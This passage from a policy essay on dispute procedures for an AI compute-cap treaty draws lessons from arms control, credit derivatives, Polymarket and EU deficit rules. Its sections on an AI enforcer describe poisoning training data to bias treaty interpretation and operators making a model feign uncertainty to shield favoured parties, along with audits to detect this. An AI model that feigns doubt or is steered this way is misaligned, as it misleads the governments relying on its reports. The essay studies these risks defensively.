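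Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran called the European notice "null and void" on the grounds that the three governments had bypassed the deal's own dispute procedure. That procedure went through the Joint Commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board, and could take about 35 days. The Europeans had started it in January 2020, but it did not resolve the dispute. Russia added that the Europeans had themselves breached the deal by imposing their own sanctions. The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participating state.

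The British reading seems stronger on the wording, because paragraph 11 of the resolution depends on what the notifying state "believes". Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) accepts that the paragraph mentions only the notice and the 30 days, but sets out Iran's charge of bad faith. Iran had reached an understanding with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September about inspections, and the Europeans went ahead anyway. Paragraph 11 does not settle that charge, and no court has ruled on it.

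An earlier attempt to use snapback also failed because of a dispute over the notice. The United States tried it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost no other country applied them.

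In 2015 Russia's ambassador praised the Iran nuclear deal's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements (United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015)). But the filters gave no one authority to decide whether a notice was valid. Reverse voting removed the veto over sanctions, so governments argued about the notice instead. An AI treaty should define who may give the notice that starts a deadline, and let a neutral panel settle any dispute about that within a day or two.

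The automatic rule also did not cover monitoring. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions are still in effect, but the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed to monitor them. According to Anadolu, Russia says resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, whereas France says the sanctions had lawfully returned before then. In September 2026 Russia and China were still opposing a push to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A treaty that automatically restores a penalty should also automatically fill the posts needed to monitor it.

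### The timetable in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines but no default for what applies while a question is pending. Under its Article XI, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, halving its ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly. According to the notes to the related treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even five days may be too long. The 1996 test-ban treaty allows only 48 hours for clarification, presumably because the aftershocks and radioactive gases from an underground explosion soon fade.

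These deadlines apply to the accused party. Article XI sets no deadlines for the Executive Council, which rules on the complaint, and has no rule on what the accused may do in the meantime, although another part of the draft lets the technical body pause a run. If a rival complained on day 1, State A would have to explain itself by day 6, four days before the combined total could reach the cap. The Council could then ask for more documents and hold closed sessions until the run was over.

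The draft's challenge inspections have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a state must give access within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, whereas under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's own council votes to stop it. A founding member could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre by voting against it.

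Scher and colleagues hope that the timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for rulings before taking protective action, which in the draft can mean sabotage or air strikes. They acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The rule that applies while a question is pending probably matters more here than the deadline for an answer. If State A's run continues, its rival knows it can prevent the model only before day 20 and may act on day 19. If inspectors can confirm that the run has stopped, the rival can still wait for a ruling on day 90.

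### Judging in days

People can decide quickly if the arrangements are made in advance. Since 1996 the Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent arbitrators to each Olympic Games, where its rules call for a decision within 24 hours of an application. Some of these disputes depend on what an eligibility rule means. But the arbitrators work with a familiar body of rules, and the losing side can't respond with military force. At the EU's Court of Justice, even the urgent procedure, used for cases such as those involving people in custody, usually takes several months.

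Most of the delay in a new case can come before anyone starts considering it. Under NAFTA, the parties to an investment dispute had 90 days to form a tribunal before an outside official could fill the empty seats. By then, State A's run would have been over for more than two months. A standing panel removes that delay. Its members would already be appointed, have security clearance and know the earlier rulings, and a rota would keep three of them on call at all times. However, the parties would be paying members who often had no cases to decide.

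A deadline can also be too short. Using the values in Section 4, a three-day ruling on State A is better than a ten-day one only if its error rate is less than about nine percentage points higher. Counting the effect on later cases makes that margin smaller. Members with less time may also rely more on the enforcer's file.

Commercial arbitration separates urgent decisions from final ones. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a party that cannot wait for a tribunal can ask for an emergency arbitrator, who normally has 15 days to issue an order. The full tribunal can later change or cancel that order. Under an AI treaty, the panel members on call could likewise decide only whether a disputed training run must stop for now. They would need to check that the question is genuine and consider whether wrongly stopping the run or wrongly letting it continue would do harm that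 could not be undone. Their order would set no precedent, and the full panel could then take 30 days to decide what "training run" means.

For State A, the members on call could order by day 2 that the run stop on day 10. If the full panel ruled on day 30, State A would lose at most 20 days.

The treaty could avoid even that delay by requiring notice of any run that trains on another model's outputs. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors must approve a run of this size before it starts, so they would already have State A's plan. With 30 days' notice, the panel could answer before the run started, and the treaty would not need a rule for what applies in the meantime.

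## Preventing parties from creating doubt on purpose

Notice and short deadlines work well when both sides want an answer, but a party that benefits from delay would rather prolong the doubt or create more of it. Although designers can't know a government's motives, they can work out when it would benefit from creating ambiguity and change the rules to remove that benefit.

### How long a delay has to last

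Suppose a party gains 3 a day by continuing a disputed activity while the case is pending. It has a 50% chance of losing and faces a penalty of 80 if it does. The expected penalty is 40, so the party profits if the ruling takes more than about 13 days. If a losing party must also hand back what it gained, it keeps the 3 a day only when it wins, and the break-even point rises to about 27 days.

If a party gains g per day while its case is pending and has a probability q of losing and incurring a penalty P, it breaks even after qP / g days if it keeps its gains, or after qP / ((1 − q)g) days if it must return them when it loses.

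| Chance of losing | Break-even if the party keeps its gain | Break-even if a losing party returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 13 days | 27 days |
| 75% | 20 days | 80 days |
| 90% | 24 days | 240 days |

Recovery is a better tool than a larger penalty because it mainly affects parties with bad cases, while a larger penalty also deters parties whose doubts are real.

These figures compare disputing with complying, but a party already caught in a breach has to choose between disputing and admitting. If it admits, it loses the full 80 at once, so disputing always looks better, even with a 90% chance of losing the case, unless the treaty rewards admission. With recovery and a 30-day answer, the party expects to lose 63 by disputing, so it will admit the breach only if it would lose less than that by admitting.

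The gain from each day of delay also depends on which rule applies while the case is pending. If State A has to stop the disputed conduct, it gains nothing by waiting, but a rival that benefits when State A's chips are idle has a reason to raise a groundless question. Defences against manufactured ambiguity therefore have to apply to accusers too.

A dispute procedure may change what states do long before any dispute. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models two states that quarrel over a prize. Each secretly decides whether to arm, at a cost, and then they bargain. If their demands are incompatible, they fight, and the war destroys part of the prize. Peace talks without a mediator make war less likely for any given level of arms. But because the states expect the talks to do this, arming becomes less risky and they arm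 more. When the cost of arming is moderate, war is more likely overall than it would be without the talks.

By analogy, a state that expects a mild argument instead of a penalty may plan its training runs closer to the cap. The analogy is loose because the model concerns war, nobody in it can inspect or enforce, and it contains no data. Meirowitz and colleagues also found that one kind of mediation reduces both war and arming. The mediator hears each side separately and controls what each learns about the other, which limits what a weak state gains by pretending to be strong. A referral procedure should likewise let a party gain as little as possible by pretending to have a doubt.

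### A radar with a cover story

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Standing Consultative Commission failed to settle, is unusually well documented because Soviet officials later explained how it came about. The ABM Treaty limited powerful radars but exempted those for "tracking objects in outer space" (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), and the Soviet cover story relied on this exemption.

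Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet experts to describe how the radar's site was chosen. A lawful site in the far north, such as Noril'sk, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose an inland site because it was cheaper. Krepon calls the space-tracking story "not entirely false". The radar had been under construction for several years when an American satellite spotted it in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

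The doubt did not last inside the Soviet government. In a note of December 1986, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland (Katayev (1986)). The same note mentions the "numerous explanations" Moscow had given the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert still gave that explanation, and he offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Soviet negotiators also responded with an accusation about an American radar in Greenland.

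Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze abandoned that explanation in September 1989, when he told the US Secretary of State that the Soviets had built an early-warning radar there for convenience and to save money. He then told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

The cover story prolonged the dispute for six years, but the radar never became operational. It also held up the further arms treaties that Moscow wanted. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that Washington could conclude no further agreement on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood, and that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough. Delay stopped benefiting Moscow once another agreement depended on settling the dispute.

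The treaty's weak point was an exception based on purpose. The same machine could track both satellites and missiles, and only its owner knew which it was meant for. A training cap that exempted runs "for safety research" would have the same flaw. Katayev reached his conclusion from the direction of the antenna alone, without needing to know the machine's purpose, and treaty drafters should prefer tests of that kind.

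### Satellite or missile

North Korea's 2012 launch is a less certain case because the doubt already existed when the two sides made their deal. On 29 February the United States and North Korea announced the Leap Day agreement, under which North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site, and the United States would send 240,000 tons of food. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. It insisted that this was "fundamentally different" from launching a long-range missile. The State Department replied that its negotiators had called any satellite launch a deal-breaker (Arms Control Today's *N. Korean Launch Plan Puts Deal at Risk* (2012)).

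The North Korean argument was weak in substance, because rockets that launch satellites use much the same technology as long-range missiles, but it was stronger on the wording. Ford (2012), a former US arms control official, pointed out in *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"* that both governments had announced a halt to "long-range missile launches". A 2009 Security Council resolution, which the United States had promoted, had banned "any launch using ballistic missile technology", and even North Korea seemed to accept that those words covered satellites. Ford suspected that the two sides had agreed on a phrase and meant different things by it.

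North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April, and it broke up soon after lift-off. Three days later, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2012) condemned the launch as a serious violation of its resolutions "even if characterized as a satellite launch". The Arms Control Association reported that the United States cancelled the food aid. North Korea declared itself no longer bound by the February deal.

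A standing panel could have ruled on the phrase in the 28 days between the announcement and the launch. That would probably not have stopped North Korea, which had already rejected the Security Council's clearer ban. But a ruling would have shown whether the Leap Day agreement itself covered satellites, a question the Security Council's statement did not address. North Korea also disclosed its reading before it acted, whereas the Soviets hid the radar until a satellite found it. A treaty should punish concealment more heavily than a bad argument made openly.

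### A default made to order

The market for credit default swaps has an established procedure for disputed cases, and one group of investors found a way to exploit the rules. A credit default swap is a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays regular premiums, and the seller pays out if the company suffers a "credit event", such as failing to pay at least $1 million that it owes. Most contracts use standard terms published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), so a single decision can settle thousands of them.

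A Determinations Committee of 15 financial firms, ten dealers and five investors, makes that decision. Any market participant can ask it whether a credit event has occurred. ISDA (2012) explained that decisions on what the terms mean need 12 of the 15 votes. If fewer than 12 agree, the question goes to an external review panel, so a split committee delays the answer but cannot block it.

The abuse involved Hovnanian, an American homebuilder that needed to refinance its debt. *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2018) describes the deal. The investment firm GSO bought a large amount of default protection on Hovnanian and offered it unusually cheap loans. In return, a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's bonds, and Hovnanian would deliberately miss a $1.04 million interest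 payment to that subsidiary. Hovnanian had the money and would pay every other bondholder. The missed payment was just large enough to count as a credit event and far too small to trigger defaults on the company's other debts. The deal also created a low-interest bond that would trade at a low price, which increased the payout on the default protection.

Solus, a fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection, sued. In January 2018 the judge refused to block the deal, partly because ISDA could change its own terms. A former head of ISDA had testified for Solus that the market needed a clear rule, and that a ban on engineered defaults would require examining the company's intentions.

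Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May. By the end of the month the two funds had settled their lawsuit and Hovnanian had paid the interest within the grace period, so no credit event occurred. BloombergQuint (2018) reported that the company kept its cheap financing. The pressure had come from the lawsuit and the regulators. Staff of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, had warned in the *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018) that such deals might be market manipulation.

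State A's two runs resemble this deal. Hovnanian's payment was 4% above a threshold and State A's runs are each below one, but both parties arranged their conduct around the threshold without serving its purpose. However, GSO's intention was never in doubt, whereas State A may have had sound engineering reasons for its two runs.

### Writing a clause against abuse

ISDA changed the contract the following year so that a missed payment no longer counts unless it results from, or causes, a deterioration in the company's finances (ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019)). The guidance lists signs that a default is artificial, such as an arrangement whose essential purpose is a payout on the swaps, a company with enough cash to pay, and a missed payment that affects only the company's affiliates. No single sign is decisive, and the committee may presume that a default is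 genuine if nothing suggests otherwise. The new terms took effect in January 2020, after more than 1,300 market participants had agreed to apply them to existing contracts (Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020)).

The test relies mainly on effect rather than intention, which partly answers the objection raised in court. But Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) described the test as a "subjective determination". ISDA acknowledges that the clause may exclude some missed payments that nobody arranged to benefit from the swaps, so an honest buyer of protection could go unpaid.

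An AI treaty could copy the approach by counting linked training runs as one when the later model gets most of its ability from the earlier one. Inspectors could test this by comparing the later model with one trained from scratch on the same amount of computation. The clause would leave honest parties uncertain, because ordinary engineering often reuses earlier models and nobody could be sure where "most" begins. Only the interpretive body should apply such a clause, because an enforcer that could override the plain text whenever it suspected a trick would be deciding the questions it is supposed to refer.

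### When people with a stake decide

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if the event happens. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed results, with one vote per token. The rules did not stop voters from betting on the questions they decided.

In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Token holders resolved the question as "yes" although the two countries had signed nothing. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its clarification, but refused refunds. That summer, bettors staked well over $100 million on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a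 suit, but the token holders decided it was not one.

The vague wording came from whoever wrote the questions, so these are not clear cases of manufactured ambiguity. They do show how tempting it is to exploit a vague question when people with a stake in the answer can vote on it. The comparison with a treaty is otherwise weak, since anonymous bettors have no lasting relationship to protect.

### Doubt planted in the enforcer

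An enforcer that refers cases when it is unsure gives parties a reason to make it unsure. A party could do this through the material it submits in a case, or long before the case, through the documents models learn about the law from.

Deeks and Hollis describe the second danger in *Large Language Models and International Law*. If models favour the views that appear most often in their training data, governments have an incentive to fill the internet with their preferred reading of a treaty. Deeks and Hollis stress that they have no data to prove that models work this way.

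Parties could influence even a model limited to official records. Deeks and Hollis note that, for a model built on United Nations documents, states would still decide how many documents to submit and what goes into them. A treaty organisation could reduce this influence by recording each party's position once, however often the party repeats it. It could also run the panel of models twice, with and without documents written after the dispute began, and tell the interpretive body if the doubt appears only when those documents are included. This would slightly disadvantage honest parties, since the Vienna rules let interpreters consider later practice and some new documents are legitimate evidence of it.

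The form of the question matters too. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested seven models on a transcript that contained no information about a patient's pain, so the models should have declined to score it. Whether they did depended on the wording of the prompt. Requiring an answer and recording the stated confidence gave a steadier measure. An enforcer should therefore always record a probability, as Section 3 proposed, and never treat "unclear" alone as grounds for referral.

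### Doubt as a favour

The enforcer's operator can also abuse referral. If the rule for pending cases lets conduct continue, an operator that wants to spare a friendly government only has to make the enforcer seem unsure. The case then goes to the interpretive body, and the conduct continues without anyone openly refusing to enforce the treaty.

A party can create doubt through ordinary settings, such as the confidence threshold for referring a case. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's decision to decline a question depended on its confidence and, more heavily, on the threshold it was told to use. Whoever writes the enforcer's instructions therefore controls much of the referral rate, so the parties should set them jointly and log every change.

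A model's explanation for declining to answer is poor evidence of genuine doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on questions they had declined when "unknown" was an option. Without that option, they answered about 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But when asked why they had declined, they attributed it to the question in at least 94.6% of cases.

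*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest operator could make a model look unsure about people it chose while the model's answers stayed as accurate as before. For example, a lender could send certain applicants into a long review instead of rejecting them openly. In a test on loan data, overall accuracy only moved from 91.7% to 91.8%, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing. But the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy tripled.

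They propose that an auditor detect this abuse by running the model on cases with known answers and looking for groups of cases in which it is right much more often than its confidence suggests. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, can show that the operator used the real model while keeping the model's contents secret. This is attractive for a treaty whose parties distrust each other's access to the enforcer.

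Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the audit fails if its test cases don't include the favoured group, and that poor calibration can have innocent causes. The proofs were also slow, taking more than five minutes per item for one image model, and the language models in an enforcer would be far larger.

For a treaty, the known answers would be the interpretive body's rulings. Suppose the enforcer refers 20 cases about one government, each with a stated 55% chance of a breach, and the body finds a breach in 18. If the 55% were honest and the cases independent, 18 or more breaches would occur about once in a thousand times. The test needs many cases, though, and it would not reveal feigned doubt if the body were lenient towards the same government. It would also miss an operator that feigned doubt only once, in the case that mattered most. Swapping the parties' names, as suggested in Section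 3, is a better check on a single case, provided that someone other than the operator runs it.

### Asking first

If parties can request an advance ruling, a party that did not ask has a weaker claim to leniency on the grounds of doubt. Honest parties, however, must reveal their plans and wait for an answer, and less honest parties can learn from a published ruling exactly how close to the line they may go. The body can reduce the burden on honest parties by hearing the request in private and publishing the ruling without the technical details.

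A party can also use advance questions to gain an advantage in a dispute that has already begun. In March 2018, while the Hovnanian lawsuit was pending, someone asked the Determinations Committee to interpret one of the clauses at issue as a question of general interest. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2018) published an objection that the committee would be deciding a live dispute without its facts. A treaty should let a party ask about its own plans if it includes the facts, but once a dispute has begun, the interpretive body should answer the question only as part of that case.

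### Backdating the penalty

If penalties run from the first act instead of from the ruling, a party that delays risks a larger penalty. In the earlier example, a party with a 50% chance of losing gains nothing on average from delay if the charge is 6 for each day since the act. For a party with a 90% chance of losing, a daily charge of about 3.3 is enough, because that party is more likely to have to pay.

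Financial contracts already work with backdated decisions. *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (Arnold, 2025) describes a question about the packaging company Ardagh that split the Determinations Committee and was decided by an external review panel. In December 2025 the panel ruled that a credit event had occurred as of 29 September, 77 days earlier and well before Ardagh completed its restructuring. Arnold's firm represented the winning side, but nobody disputes the date of the ruling. Investors can accept backdating partly because the decision only moves money between them.

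A government that relied on a reasonable reading will resent a penalty for the months before anyone told it the reading was wrong. But if the treaty took back only the gain whenever a reading was reasonable, a party would lose nothing by acting on such a reading until someone corrected it. The treaty should waive the penalty for a party that asked first and held off until the answer came, and reduce it for a party that disclosed its conduct and honestly saw no doubt.

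Deleting State A's model would not recover the whole gain. One alternative would be to lower the cap on State A's next run by the excess, here 0.3 × 10^24 operations.

### Charging for baseless questions

A fee for baseless referrals has to be large to deter them by itself. Suppose a party has a 90% chance of losing and keeps the 3 a day it gains while waiting for an answer. If the answer takes 60 days, the party gains 180 and expects a penalty of 72. The fee would need to exceed 120, which is more than the penalty for the breach. In 2025 a typical bond for disputing a Polymarket result was $750, which was too small to matter to anyone with a large bet.

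Quick dismissal is a stronger deterrent. If the small panel from Section 2 rejects the question in three days, the party gains only 9, so the expected penalty of 72 is more than enough to deter it. The fee can then be modest and mainly cover the panel's costs.

Even a modest fee burdens a poor state more than a rich one, and new arguments often look baseless at first. The panel should therefore charge a fee only if its members agree unanimously that no reasonable lawyer could have raised the question. Accusers should face the same fee, because otherwise a rival could freeze State A's runs with groundless complaints for free.

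### When a party withholds the facts

A rule of adverse inference lets a body assume that facts a party refuses to disclose would count against that party. The Soviet government knew what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for, and under such a rule its silence would have hurt its case.

International judges have been careful about drawing conclusions from a party's refusal to produce evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sought compensation for two warships damaged by mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. But when Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

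Honest governments also keep secrets about chips, data centres and military projects, and a broad rule would force them to choose between revealing those secrets and being found in breach. The inference should apply only if the body asked a specific question, offered a confidential way to answer it, and got no answer. In State A's case, it might ask whether the two runs had a common plan and let an inspector read the planning documents on site.

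### Publishing who asks

The organisation could publish each party's referral rate and how the referred questions were resolved. This would take little effort and would help other governments notice a party whose compliance is always in doubt. It would also show whether the enforcer was unusually uncertain about one country.

Readers of a ranking by referral rate could mistake chance for guilt. Suppose parties on average have 1% of their assessed events referred, and one party has 6 referrals from 300 events, twice the expected number. A party with the average rate would have six or more referrals by chance about 8% of the time, and among ten such parties, at least one would more likely than not reach six. A country with ambitious laboratories will also have more unclear cases than one that only runs old models, and fear of a bad ranking might stop it from asking about them when it should.

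The organisation should therefore publish several years of data together, and separate the questions the enforcer referred from those the parties raised. The timing and outcome of the questions are more informative than their number. A party that asks often and wins half the time is probably working close to the limits of what the rules allow. One that asks mainly when a training run is about to finish, and nearly always loses, deserves a closer look.

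## Keeping the threat of enforcement credible

Referring a case to a human body can weaken a treaty, even when the referral is sincere and timely. The accused party gets a hearing before people who may prefer not to punish it, and other governments will notice how often such hearings occur.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling started from the fact that carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it. A government that cuts off a rival's chip supply to punish a treaty breach loses sales and invites retaliation, and it cannot undo the breach. The rival knows this, so it expects to be able to talk the government out of punishing it.

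Schelling proposed making a threat credible by giving up the ability to back down, visibly and in advance. One of his methods was to hire an agent whose instructions are hard to change. He also noted that a car insurer can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because an insurer that backs down will face tougher claims after later accidents.

An AI enforcer that applies penalties by itself is close to the agent Schelling described. Arguing with it achieves nothing, because it has no chip sales to protect and needs no favours from the accused. Referral lets the accused argue its case to people who may answer to governments that do have such interests.

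Schelling also saw that a commitment is dangerous when the party making it has misjudged the situation. He suggested that a threat could be made smaller by making it only probable. Referring a case makes the penalty probable rather than certain, and the penalty still deters if its probability is high enough.

### How much deterrence a referral costs

A penalty deters a breach if

gain < d × [(1 − r) + r × v] × P

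where d is the chance that the enforcer detects the breach, r the chance that it refers the case, v the chance that the body upholds the penalty, and P the size of the penalty. The formula assumes that the enforcer always punishes a breach it detects and does not refer.

Suppose a breach is worth 50 to a party, the penalty is 100 and d is 0.9. With no referrals, the expected penalty is 90 and the breach is not worthwhile. If the enforcer refers 60% of such cases and the body upholds only 20% of the penalties, the expected penalty falls to 46.8 and the breach becomes worthwhile. If the body upholds 60%, the expected penalty is 68.4 and the party is still deterred. The break-even value of v is about 0.26.

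The table gives the lowest v that still deters, for breaches of different value.

| Gain from the breach | 30% of breaches referred | 60% referred | All referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Any | Any | 0.33 |
| 50 | Any | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The r in the formula differs from the overall referral rate. The enforcer in Section 4 might refer only 16 of 10,000 events a year, but a government that plans a breach can choose conduct that the text covers poorly, which brings its r close to 1. For example, the enforcer will refer State A's case and estimates a 55% chance of a breach ruling, so the expected penalty is 49.5, slightly less than the gain of 50. That isn't clearly a fault in the treaty, since the text may well permit what State A did.

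v is the chance that the body reads the text against the accused multiplied by the chance that it then lets the penalty stand. If State A's case has a 55% chance of a reading against the accused and the body waives half of the penalties, v drops from 0.55 to about 0.28, even though the law is no less clear.

### Twenty-seven years of deficit rules

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact is a long-running test of that second part. It aims to keep government deficits below 3% of GDP. In 1995 the German finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed automatic penalties for countries that exceeded the limit. In the version governments agreed to in 1997, the European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors budgets and recommends action, but the finance ministers decide, meeting as the Council of the EU.

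The Pact is a useful but imperfect comparison for an AI treaty. Governments judge other governments, as they would on a treaty council, and the deficit figures are mostly undisputed. But the ministers have mainly decided whether to punish and have seldom interpreted the rules.

France and Germany both ran deficits above 3% of GDP in the early 2000s. In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to find that neither had done enough and to move them a step closer to fines. Each country could vote on the other's case but not its own. The proposals fell short of the two-thirds majority they needed, and the ministers adopted conclusions that put both procedures on hold.

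The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice held that it could not annul the failed vote, because a failure to reach a majority is not a decision. The Court did annul the conclusions, because the Council had suspended the procedure and changed its own earlier recommendations in ways the EU treaty did not allow. The ruling made no practical difference to France or Germany, which paid nothing, and in 2005 the governments made the Pact more flexible.

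After the debt crisis, a 2011 reform applied reverse voting to fines on euro-area countries. Once the Council found that a country had taken no effective action, the Commission would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP, which would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days.

Spain and Portugal reached that stage in July 2016. Spain could have been fined about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers did not object. Reverse voting had made it harder for ministers to reject the Commission's proposals, but it could not secure a fine when the Commission proposed none.

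### Smaller fines since 2024

The 2024 reform instead judges countries mainly by the growth of their net spending and sets much lower fines, in the hope that the Council will be more willing to impose them. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* puts the maximum fine at 0.05% of GDP, payable every six months until the country acts.

The first result was mild. In June 2025 the Council found that Romania, which had the EU's largest deficit, had taken no effective action. The Council then had to report the failure to the EU's heads of government, according to its *Ecofin report to the European Council on an Article 126(8) Decision* (2025). Romania could not be fined because it is outside the euro area. Within three weeks the Council gave Romania until 2030 to correct the deficit, according to Agence Europe's *Council formally opens excessive deficit procedure for Austria*.

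Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, is the first serious test of the lower fines. The Council of the EU (2026) opened a procedure against it in July and asked for measures by 15 October. On 24 November the Commission recommended that the Council find that neither Bulgaria nor Hungary had taken effective action. The procedures for the other eight countries are on hold (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). Hungary's had also been on hold until then, because the Commission had judged its response adequate in June (The Brussels Times, *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny*). Only Bulgaria faces a fine, because Hungary does not use the euro.

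The fine proposed for Bulgaria's excessive deficit is tiny. 李 (2026), in the Xinhua report *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, puts it at up to 0.02% of GDP, renewable every six months. Bulgaria's deficit is heading for 5% of GDP, so one payment would equal about a hundredth of the year's excess over the EU's 3% limit. BlackSeaNews' *ЄС може накласти штраф до 23 млн євро на Болгарію*, citing Politico, gives the maximum as €23 million. The finance ministers still have to approve the fine.

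In The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026), Prime Minister Roumen Radev argues that no country ever paid one of the old fines because they were over ten times larger than the new ones. He has an interest in the matter, but the record fits his explanation. Under the formula, the new fine, if it were certain, would deter about as much as the old one with a 10% chance of payment. A government that had watched France, Germany, Spain and Portugal escape fines would probably have put its own chance of paying below 10%.

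No EU country has ever paid a fine for its deficit. The EU has never suspended funds either, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). It came closest in 2012, when the Council voted to withhold €495 million from Hungary but lifted the measure before it took effect. A Council decision against Bulgaria would also oblige the Commission to propose suspending funds, though the suspension would not be automatic (The Sofia Globe's *Proposal to fine Bulgaria has no connection to introduction of the euro* (2026)).

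The EU has, however, fined governments for false statistics. In 2015 the Council fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and in 2018 it fined Austria for similar conduct in Salzburg. The fines were small, and deception is harder to excuse than a recession. Still, the Council punished false reports about deficits even though it would not punish excessive deficits, which supports the case in Section 8 for punishing concealment most heavily.

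The Pact had some effect even without fines. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018) that deficits clustered around the limit and that very large ones became less common. Governments also care about lenders, voters and reputation, which the formula leaves out. Radev called the fine "symbolic" in financial terms but conceded that it harms Bulgaria's reputation. An AI treaty could not rely on reputation as much, because a government that believes a larger model will give it a lasting military lead may accept a good deal of embarrassment.

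### What a safety valve buys

The Pact's history makes a strict system look attractive, but governments may refuse to sign one. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments cannot predict how much pressure they will face at home. Under a rigid agreement, a government under heavy pressure breaks the rules, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets it suspend its obligations for a while and then resume them.

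An escape clause works only if using it carries a penalty. Without one, governments will use the clause all the time, but if the penalty is too high, they will cheat instead. Accepting the penalty also signals that a government means to comply again later. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable.

The EU's escape clause for defence, by contrast, is free to use, but the Council limits its size and purpose. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Stability and Growth Pact* describes an allowance of 1.5% of GDP. Finland's planned deficit of 4.3% for 2025 was within 1.5 points of the 3% limit, yet the Council opened a procedure because defence did not fully explain the excess. Such a clause can still hide large deficits. Belgium counts as compliant partly because of the defence allowance, although the Commission forecasts that its deficit will reach 5.7%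 of GDP in 2028 without new measures, tied with France for the highest in the euro area.

A party that uses an escape clause admits that the rule applies and pays for an exception, whereas a party that asks for a referral maintains that it has broken nothing. If a treaty offered only referral, a government that needed an exception would have to pretend that the rule was unclear. An AI treaty could therefore let parties buy short delays in reporting or inspection at a fixed price. Selling extra computation would be riskier, because the cap on computation exists to prevent models that nobody knows how to control, and a later payment can't make such a model safe.

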